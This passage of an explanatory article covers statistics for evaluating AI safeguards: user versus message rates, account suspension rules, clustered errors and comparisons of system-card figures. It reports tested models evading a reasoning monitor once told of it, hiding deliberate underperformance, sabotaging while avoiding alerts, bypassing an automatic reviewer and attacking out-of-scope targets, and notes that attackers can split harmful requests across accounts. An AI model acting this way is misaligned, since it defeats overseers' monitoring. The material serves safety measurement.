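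In general, the ratio of the two rates is:

user share ÷ message share = average messages per user ÷ average relevant messages per affected user

The user share can also be smaller than the message share. If those 15 people each sent 60 relevant messages, the message share would be about 0.18%. The user share also depends on the reporting period, because a monthly figure counts anyone affected in any week of the month, while the message share may stay the same.

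The two suicide figures also use different criteria. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap between them would probably be wider under a single definition.

The Decoder converts the user shares into numbers of people. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. A company should use this figure to estimate how many people might need help, and the message rate to estimate how many messages a monitor will flag.

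All these estimates come from imperfect detection. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 0.01% of messages are relevant, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,090 messages in a million, only 90 correctly, so the flag rate would be about 11 times the true prevalence. OpenAI does not give the error rates of its detection tools in its post, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

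These figures describe users' messages, not how often ChatGPT replied badly. In more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% of messages would not give the rate of bad replies in live use, because OpenAI chose the test conversations to be difficult. OpenAI also reports that bad replies fell by about 65% in live traffic, but does not give the starting rate.

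### Detection by account

A developer can also combine evidence from all of a user's activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that give more weight to context across conversations. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors examine more context.

The GPT-6 Astra system card gives examples of behaviour that can lead OpenAI to act against an account, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits or to get practical help with a biological weapon. OpenAI is less concerned about a single biological or chemical answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. That reasoning is weaker for harms that require only one answer.

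Per-output sensitivity can greatly understate how well this kind of system works. Suppose a classifier blocks only 20% of harmful outputs, and a malicious user would obtain 20 harmful outputs if nothing stopped them. A legitimate user generates 1,000 harmless outputs, of which the classifier wrongly flags 0.1%. If all errors are independent and suspension is immediate, different suspension rules give these results:

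| Rule | Malicious accounts suspended | Harmful outputs that reach a malicious user, on average | Legitimate accounts suspended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block flagged outputs only | 0% | 16.0 | 0% |
| Also suspend after one flag | 98.8% | 4.0 | 63.2% |
| Also suspend after three flags | 79.4% | 10.9 | 8.0% |
| Also suspend after five flags | 37.0% | 14.7 | 0.4% |

With the three-flag rule, the system detects 79.4% of malicious accounts, although its per-output sensitivity is still 20%. Per-account sensitivity does not measure how many harmful outputs users receive, and the average malicious user receives about 11. If a user finishes in an afternoon and reviewers take a day to suspend the account, the user receives all 16 unblocked outputs, but per-account sensitivity is still 79.4%.

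The last column shows why developers don't suspend everyone after one flag. A security researcher may trigger many flags while doing legitimate work. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" in fields like security research and offers verified researchers separate access.

An account doesn't always correspond to one person. An attacker who spreads 20 harmful outputs evenly over ten accounts produces only two on each, so no account can reach three flags. A business, on the other hand, may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

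To estimate per-account sensitivity in live traffic, reviewers need to randomly sample accounts that the system did not flag and read each account's activity as a whole. Sampling single outputs would miss harmful projects built from harmless-looking steps. It would also over-represent heavy users, since an account with 500 outputs is 100 times as likely as an account with five to supply any given output in the sample.

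## Uncertainty when results are not independent

Five hundred outputs from one account provide less evidence about a classifier than 500 unrelated outputs. If the user always writes in a language that the classifier handles badly, most of the 500 results will be the same. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, so they understate the uncertainty of a rate calculated from such data.

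Outputs from one conversation share a topic and often a way of disguising the request. Attempts at one goal share that goal's difficulty, and queries from one attacker share that person's skill and preferred techniques. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, points out that turns in a conversation are inherently dependent, because each reply depends on everything before it and the user then reacts to the reply. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that report statistics on individual turns, and 26 of them did not correct for this dependence.

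### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results in each group, such as the outputs in a conversation. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in the results that lies between groups. It is 0 if results from the same conversation are no more alike than results from different ones, and 1 if all results within each conversation are the same. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

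With ten outputs per conversation and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 10,000 outputs give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. The confidence interval should be about 2.3 times (the square root of 5.5) as wide as one that assumes independence. A weak correlation can widen the interval even more when episodes are long. In agent runs of 100 actions, ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 10.9.

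*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, just as a test may make repeated attempts at each goal. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found correlations between ratings of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If the correlation is ρ, repeated ratings can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two when ρ is 0.5.

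Scores that carry over from turn to turn are also highly correlated. In Schessl's 202 conversations, 11,639 pairs of turns were equivalent to only about 435 independent observations for running totals, but 10,394 for a measure of how far each turn moved from the previous one. Scores from a guardrail that keeps a moving average, or rescores the growing transcript, would probably be correlated more like the running totals. The conversations came from only five people, so they may not have been independent of one another either.

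When groups differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using their average size for m, but this can understate the uncertainty. In the invented example, 50 harmful conversations have one harmful output and 50 have five, an average of three. With ρ = 0.5, the average gives a design effect of 2, but using each conversation's actual size gives 2.7, because most of the harmful outputs are in the larger groups.

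### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator with the full results can skip the estimate of ρ and calculate a clustered standard error. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the clustered version from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. For sensitivity per output, the steps are:

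1. Calculate the overall sensitivity.
2. Score each harmful output 1 if detected and 0 if missed, and subtract the overall sensitivity.
3. Add up these differences within each conversation.
4. Square each conversation's total, add the squares together and take the square root.
5. Divide by the number of harmful outputs.

If the classifier in the invented example catches either all or none of the harmful outputs in each conversation, at the same rate for both types of conversation, the totals are 0.4 or −0.6 for conversations with one harmful output and 2 or −3 for those with five. The clustered standard error is 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 from the ordinary formula, so the interval around the 60% sensitivity is about 48% to 72% instead of 54% to 66%.

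Miller found similar gaps on real tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator can't know in advance how large the gap will be, and libraries such as *evalci* (2026) now make the clustered standard error easy to calculate.

Deciding what to treat as a cluster is harder. If one attacker reuses a template in 63 conversations, clustering by conversation still treats the 63 results as independent, so the evaluator should cluster by attacker. Results on the same topic can also be correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine comparisons between language models on a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to settle four of the comparisons if all questions were independent, and five or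 six if questions on the same subject were correlated.

Dependence can also make a comparison more precise when two classifiers run on the same conversations. A hard conversation tends to lower both sensitivities, and much of that shared variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on each item. If each sensitivity has a standard error of 5.9 points and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 3.7 points. Treating the two tests as separate samples would give 8.3 points.

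### Resampling whole episodes

Some measures have no simple formula for the standard error, such as precision after merging repeat flags, or AUROC over conversations. A bootstrap can handle these by simulating new samples from the existing one:

1. Draw episodes at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample has as many episodes as the original.
2. Keep everything in each drawn episode, including all its flags and labels.
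3. Recalculate the rate on the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A bootstrap should resample whole conversations, because resampling single outputs loses the correlation between outputs from the same conversation. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling single responses instead of whole prompts made some intervals about a third too narrow. If the evaluator chose fixed numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the bootstrap should resample each group separately.

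Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Neither method works well with only a few clusters, and five attackers count as only five clusters however many queries they send.

### The same goals or new ones

Whether repeated attempts add information depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different uncertainty intervals.

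Take a test of 100 attack goals with an average success rate of 30% and ρ = 0.5 between attempts at the same goal. The 95% intervals would be:

| What the interval covers | 10 attempts per goal | 100 attempts per goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success rate on these 100 goals | ±2.0 points | ±0.6 points |
| Average success rate on all goals of this kind | ±6.7 points | ±6.4 points |
| Ordinary formula, treating every attempt as independent | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |

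Making ten times as many attempts gives a much more precise rate for the 100 chosen goals but almost no information about other goals. The ordinary formula is wrong for both claims. A developer checking whether a repair fixed 100 known weaknesses needs the first row, and one predicting how the system will handle new requests needs the second.

NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the variation between repeated answers together. In its tests with 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population of questions, but they require more assumptions about the data.

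Official guidance does not yet extend all of this to red teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals, but it excludes red-team testing. A draft that NIST opened for comment in January, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers only automated benchmarks.

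### When no attack succeeds

If every attempt fails, the standard error is zero and every bootstrap sample contains only failures. Both methods then give an interval from 0% to 0%, which is plainly too confident. The evaluator can instead ask how high the true success rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of n failures in a row:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent trials produce no successes, the rate is probably no higher than about 1%, which is a 95% upper bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a 1% bound requires exactly 299 clean prompts and credits the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

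The sample size n must count independent trials. If testers hold 100 conversations of ten outputs each and see nothing harmful, n = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3% and n = 100 gives 3%. The 0.3% bound is valid only if outputs in the same conversation are independent. Evaluators cannot establish that from a test with no harmful outputs, so they should use n = 100.

For universal jailbreaks, n should count people or independent lines of attack, since one jailbreak may take thousands of queries to develop. None of the roughly 183 active participants in the bounty programme for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system got all ten target questions answered. If they worked independently, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6%, so up to 16 of 1,000 similar attackers might still succeed under the same conditions. If participants shared ideas, n would be smaller and the bound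 higher.

For rare harms, a test that finds no harmful outputs may be weak evidence even when every trial is independent. A system that produces harm on 0.1% of prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and a system with half that harm rate would pass 77% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes the two. An evaluator would need about 300,000 independent trials with no harmful outputs to put the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at one in 100,000.

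A good red team can provide more evidence with less testing. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Failure would be nine times as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one. Equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would require about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But the 90% and 10% are hypothetical, and an evaluator could measure the real rates only by testing the red team on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

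### Intervals for Anthropic's four systems

The high-risk vulnerabilities that Cunningham and colleagues counted are rare enough for a Poisson interval. This interval suits events that have a small, constant and independent chance of occurring on each query. The lower limit is the average at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For one observed vulnerability, the limits are 0.025 and 5.57.

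The intervals below are a new calculation from the published counts and do not come from the paper.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
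| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and a single rate of 0.015 would be compatible with every row. For the final system, the upper limit of the interval is about 220 times the lower limit. The interval is this wide despite the 198,000 queries because relative precision depends on the number of vulnerabilities, and there was only one.

Overlapping intervals can conceal a real difference, so comparing two systems directly is better. If the oldest and the final system had the same underlying rate, the final system would account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence for a difference is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if their rate matched the oldest system's, a split at least that favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time.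 This is suggestive evidence that the newer designs are better, but it provides little evidence about which of the three is best.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the queries are not independent. A red teamer who finds a promising trick sends many variations of it, and several vulnerabilities may come from one idea. Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from five independent discoveries, an average of 2.6 each. Applying the Poisson method to the five discoveries would widen the interval from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.006–0.044. To correct for this properly, Anthropic would need to group queries and vulnerabilities by participant, and merge participants who shared a method.

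### What an interval cannot repair

A confidence interval covers only the variation between samples collected and scored in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch of units to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The same is true of comparing a one-shot success rate with a Top-1 of 392, which counts the best of 392 attempts.

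A larger sample can make a biased judge's results more misleading. For one judge described earlier, the measured success rate is about 60% when the true rate is 50%. After 10,000 independent attempts, the interval would run from 59% to 61% and exclude the true value. Correcting for the judge's error rates moves the estimate back to 50% but widens the interval to about ±1.6 points. Uncertainty about those error rates widens it further.

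An interval also can't account for attackers who differ from those in the test. The cascade's upper limit of 0.021 vulnerabilities per thousand queries applies to bounty hunters working under Anthropic's rules. More bounty queries would not have made the interval apply to the experts who later broke the same system with automated tools, because those experts were not a sample from that group.

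## What evaluators report and what a complete report states

A confidence interval describes one test under its own conditions, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know those conditions. To interpret a detection rate or an attack success rate, a reader needs to know:

1. the unit, with the counts in the numerator and denominator
2. the criterion for harm, the judge that applied it, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction
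3. the matching rule, including how early a flag has to come
4. the number of attempts at each goal, and when the attackers stopped
5. the false-positive rate in the same unit
6. the source of the test cases and the version of the test
7. the system under test, including its settings and any safeguards the evaluator switched off
8. the interval, and which results the evaluator grouped when calculating it

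Chouldechova and colleagues provide the theoretical basis for much of this list. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that two rates are comparable only if the two probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them validly. To define the probability, an evaluator has to state what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the test represents, and the attack conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining individual results into a rate for each goal.

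The guidance from NIST and the International Network supports the last item, at least for automated tests. SzCORE, from seizure detection, still has the most detailed recommendations for matching rules.

Test versions are easy to overlook. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, an agent fails if it tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has just refused its action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in 5% of runs. It failed in 7.3% on a slightly updated version, which OpenAI added to the card 19 days later.

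Instructions to the model can matter more. In simulated workplaces, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI gave both models its policy on when to ask for a user's approval, as it does by default for users, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate went from 5.5 times Astra's to 2.7 times.

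Settings can also differ within one set of results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest. Someone who combined a harm rate from the first with a capability score from the second would describe a configuration that neither test covered. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* makes its configuration clear by stating that OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters, so the results measure what the model can do, not what an ordinary user could obtain.

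### Attacks on GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card uses at least four units for attacks, and how much the model appears to have improved depends on the unit. The simplest unit is a single attack prompt from a fixed set. OpenAI reports the share of these prompts that each model refused.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6–98.7% |
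| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5–96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9–99.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Part of the jump from Sol to Astra comes from how the test was made. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra had the advantage of coming after the attacks.

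Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes them a better test of how Astra handles new attacks. But each published figure combines both halves. Astra's cybersecurity figure would be the same if it had refused every prompt from the other attackers and only 83% of those from the held-out attacker. Separate figures would show how well the training carries over to new attacks.

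The intervals are about as wide as the ordinary formula gives for 370 independent prompts per category. Prompts from one attacker may share a technique, and OpenAI does not say whether its intervals allow for this. If the prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the cybersecurity interval would run from about 86% to 97%.

In a second test, attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI plots the defender success rate against the number of attacks allowed, so readers can choose the number that fits the attacker they are worried about. This number counts whole attacks, and the accompanying text doesn't give a limit on the messages in each. The LessWrong commentary describes Astra's result as an improvement but "far from 100%".

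Both jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards in the public product, so the results describe the model alone.

The card reports prompt injection results in two more units. The defence rate, averaged over queries to the defending model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested the models on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario. OpenAI reports that this chance fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three.

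The attacks differ, so the unit explains only part of the gap between 18 and three. But a rate per query makes long attacks look less successful. If an attack fails on nine queries and succeeds on the tenth, the defender scores 90% on that attack. If every attack took ten queries and succeeded at most once, a failure rate of 0.21% per query would mean that 2.1% of attacks succeeded.

Gray Swan's 8.5% also happens to match the share of cybersecurity prompts in the fixed set that Astra did not refuse. Gray Swan's figure covers 15 attempts with safeguards enabled, while the fixed-set figure is the failure rate for a single prompt against the model alone. If a report left out these units, readers could mistake the two results for the same measurement.

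Even rates with the same number of attempts may not be comparable. Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% on the test used for Claude Opus 5 and 27.0% here. Different attacks or safeguards could explain the gap. The LessWrong commentary puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 roughly an order of magnitude ahead of Astra on prompt injection. That ranking is reliable only to the extent that the two models were tested under the same conditions.

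### Monitors and red teams around Astra

OpenAI evaluates Astra's two-tier misuse monitor end to end, which is more useful than the separate sensitivities it reported for the two stages of ChatGPT agent's monitor in 2025. The monitor blocks a harmful response only after both tiers have processed it, so readers need the sensitivity of the whole sequence.

OpenAI also tested monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself, and their sensitivity depended heavily on what they read. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. A monitor that read only the reasoning also caught every one until OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was monitoring its reasoning. That monitor's sensitivity then fell substantially, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning.

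Monitors did much worse at catching deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. It counted a case whenever a model answered a question correctly under normal instructions and wrongly when told to underperform. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases for Astra and nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none for either model. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes, which would make the measured detection rate too low.

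The test used 400 questions, with three sampled answers to each. OpenAI gives Wilson confidence intervals, which are common for percentages and treat results as independent, but three answers to the same question are probably not independent.

Whether a monitor seems to work can depend on the matching rule. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's systems while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor with access to everything Astra did, designed to flag anything suspicious, caught almost all the sabotage. In production, only a top-priority alert pages the security team, and OpenAI found that Astra sometimes avoided triggering one. These were different monitors, so the stricter rule explains only part of the difference. But if the company relies on the security team to stop sabotage, it needs to count a detection only when the monitor pages the team.

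OpenAI compares monitors across many tests using a score called g-mean², which multiplies sensitivity by the share of good behaviour that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and flags 40% of good behaviour scores 0.54, as does one that catches 60% of misbehaviour and flags 10% of good behaviour. In live traffic, where misbehaviour is rare, the first would produce about four times as many false alarms.

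It is unclear whether the card's figure for simulated conversations about mental health is a rate per reply or per conversation. OpenAI says it checks whether any reply breaks its policy, which suggests a rate per conversation, but it defines the published figure as the share of replies that comply. If every conversation had ten replies and one broke the policy, the figure would be 90% per reply and 0% per conversation.

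Elsewhere the card publishes counts, so readers can check a claim. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI's description of the reduction as "roughly half" is fair, but if the flags are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from 30% to 69%.

SecureBio's test of Astra's safeguards gives both error rates in the same unit. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse therefore fell by about half, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. A reader who saw only the results for harmful requests would miss the rise in wrongful refusals.

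The red-teaming results are harder to interpret. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to draw out help that the policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI reports the testers' level of access, which included feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, but not the number of people, hours or attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the success rate.

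OpenAI measures its automated search in computing time. It reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion of the work on Astra and over 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure covers only part of the effort, and OpenAI says its newer attackers are more efficient, so the lower figure does not mean that Astra received less testing. Computing time measures the resources used, and a reader also needs the number of goals, attempts and successes.

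### The GPT-5 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 13 months before Astra's, describes a much simpler jailbreak test. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful prompts and used language models to grade the answers. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, gave safe answers between 99.5% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the category. The results include no intervals or rate for repeated attempts.

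Those scores look better than the 11.5% refusal rate of the later GPT-5.5 Thinking on high-risk biology prompts in the Astra card. The main reason is probably that the 2025 test used known jailbreaks, while the 2026 test used prompts that automated attackers had developed against OpenAI's own models. A score near 100% on known jailbreaks was little evidence that a model would resist attacks developed that way.

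The GPT-5 card is more careful about units when it covers factual errors. OpenAI reports them both per claim and per response:

| Comparison | Reduction in incorrect claims | Reduction in responses with a major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
| gpt-5-thinking against OpenAI o3 | 65% | 78% |

A user who wants to know how often an answer contains a serious mistake needs the second column. The first column uses a different unit and also counts minor errors.

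OpenAI compared its automated grader with people who judged the same claims and found 75% agreement. When staff reviewed the disagreements, the grader tended to have caught more errors than the people had. This is more than many reports offer, but 75% agreement doesn't show how often the grader missed a real error or how often it marked a correct claim as wrong. A reader would need both rates to adjust the result for the grader's mistakes.

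### Checking four reports against the list

Institutes often publish raw counts, which are useful even in a short summary. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack open-source software projects outside its assigned task during simulated cybersecurity challenges. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Readers can use those counts to calculate a 95% interval for the second rate, which is about 0.05% to 1.4%. The institute also warns that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it's unclear how much this affected the model's behaviour.

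A guardrail's rank in a comparison can depend on how evaluators count ambiguous labels. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 publicly available classifiers on 79,331 prompts. Qwen Guard had the highest sensitivity, at 84.0%. It labels each prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and the study counted "controversial" as a flag. If the study had counted "controversial" as safe, Qwen Guard's sensitivity would have been 46.8% and it would have ranked tenth.

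Harsh and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. They report that precision falls from 89.1% to 68.8%, but the published figures imply that the false-positive rate rises from about 7% to 46%. Most of this increase doesn't show up in precision because more than half of the test prompts are unsafe.

The 46% also depends on which safe prompts were tested. They all come from one dataset, where Harsh and colleagues labelled a prompt unsafe if an automated toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Their results for other thresholds imply that about four fifths of the safe prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many were borderline. Qwen Guard would probably flag a smaller share of prompts from ordinary users. The same dataset supplies 73% of the unsafe prompts, so the reported sensitivity largely measures agreement with another classifier.

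The paper also shows why counts are worth publishing. The main results table implies a false-positive rate of about 12% for ShieldGemma, but a chart of correct and incorrect decisions implies 26%. Harsh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The table below adds Anthropic's red-teaming of its final classifier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| Fact | OpenAI, fixed attack prompts | UK AI Security Institute, as summarised by OpenAI | Anthropic, final classifier system | Harsh and colleagues |
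|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attack prompt | Simulated run | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Prompt |
| Harm and judge | Unsafe assistance; no judge error rates given with the results | Attack on an out-of-scope target; judge not named | Rubric with a half-score threshold | Mostly an automated toxicity score above 0.5 |
| Matching rule | Not needed | Not needed | More than five of eight questions answered | "Controversial" counts as a flag |
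| Attempts | One per prompt | About 500 runs per version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | One per prompt |
| False positives | Harmless requests tested separately | Not applicable | 0.05% of live queries flagged, without harm labels | Readers have to calculate the rate |
| Source of cases | Attackers aimed at earlier GPT models | Scenarios modelled on real incidents | Bounty participants | Four public datasets |
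| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Not specified | On | Classifiers tested alone |
| Interval | 95%, grouping not explained | None, but counts given | None, but counts given | None in the main results |

All four state a unit and a source. They are weakest on judge errors and on grouping related results, which often require extra labelling or analysis. Neither Anthropic nor Harsh and colleagues report a false-positive rate. Anthropic has no labels for its live traffic, but Harsh and colleagues have the data to calculate the rate.

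### Choosing the unit from the decision

A report can give several rates, but its main one should match the decision it supports.

| Decision | Unit | What should count | Error to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a response | Output | A flag before the user reads the harmful text | Harmless outputs blocked |
| Pause an agent | Episode | A flag before the harmful action takes effect | Harmless runs paused |
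| Suspend an account | Account | Suspension within a stated time | Legitimate accounts suspended |
| Release a system | Attack goal | No success within a stated budget | Harmless requests refused |

Timing matters most for the first two decisions. One of Astra's safeguards pauses the text on its way to the user when the model's internal activity looks suspicious, and a second check then decides whether to block it. Sensitivity per output describes this well because the decision comes before the user sees the text. The monitor for misaligned actions runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. If an agent deletes a database and the monitor flags it a second later, that should not count as prevention.

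The product can also limit which units an evaluator can use. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no persistent conversation identifier, so OpenAI can monitor each request but cannot join the requests into a complete run or automatically pause the conversation. A per-episode sensitivity measured in ChatGPT would not apply to those requests.

For account enforcement, the report should give the time to suspension and the harm done before it. A system that suspends 90% of malicious accounts after a week may prevent less harm than one that suspends 60% within an hour. For business accounts, the report should count individual end users where identifiers can distinguish them.

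Deciding whether to release a system requires a budget of attempts per goal, which should be based on the threat. Fifteen attempts may be realistic for a hosted service that bans attackers quickly, but even 10,000 may be too few for a model with public weights. OpenAI assumes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The total hours spent searching, reported with the number of jailbreaks found, would measure progress towards that aim better than a rate per prompt. The total should include hours spent by people who found nothing.

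### A complete report of the invented example

A complete report on the invented test of 1,000 conversations takes only ten lines. This example assumes that the conversations came from a shadow deployment, that the observed counts were close to those expected if misses are independent, and that the company also ran the 120-hour red-team campaign described earlier.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the classifier, which scores each output separately. Its flags blocked nothing during the traffic test. |
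| Test cases | 1,000 conversations of ten outputs, drawn at random from one month of traffic, with one conversation per user. |
| Harm | Three experts read every output in context and applied the published policy by majority vote. A second panel reread all 300 harmful outputs and 300 random harmless ones, and changed no labels. |
| Outputs | Flagged 180 of 300 harmful outputs (60%, interval 54–66%) and 97 of 9,700 harmless ones (1.0%, 0.8–1.2%). |
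| Conversations | Flagged a harmful output in 80 of 100 harmful conversations (80%, 71–87%): 30 of the 50 with one harmful output and all 50 with five. |
| Timing | Flagged the first harmful output in 60 of 100 harmful conversations (60%, 50–69%). |
| False alarms | Flagged at least one output in 86 of 900 harmless conversations (9.6%, 7.8–11.7%). |
| Precision | 180 of 277 flagged outputs were harmful (65%), in traffic where 3% of outputs were harmful. |
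| Attacks | With blocking on, 20 testers spent a fixed 120 hours on eight questions. Twelve of 400 conversations succeeded, using three techniques. One technique worked on all eight questions. |
| Limits | Intervals are 95% and group outputs by conversation. The test excludes harm that no single output contains. |

A developer considering whether to block outputs would look at the timing and false-alarm lines, and might well decide that interrupting 9.6% of harmless conversations is too much. A developer sending flagged conversations to reviewers would care more about the 80%.

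A reader can also see from the report that its weakest point is the labelling of harmless outputs. Even with no errors found in 300 labels, the error rate could be up to about 1%, which would mean 97 harmful outputs among the 9,700 labelled harmless. If the classifier missed all of those, its sensitivity per output would be 45% instead of 60%. The company could reduce this uncertainty by having the second panel reread more of the outputs labelled harmless.

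### Objections to fuller reporting

Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret, since attackers could use them. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its card as a public summary of an internal report and says it withheld some material, including information that could help attackers. For example, an attacker who knew that an account faces suspension after three flags could stop after two. Attackers could also use published figures for sensitivity by topic to find the area where detection is weakest.

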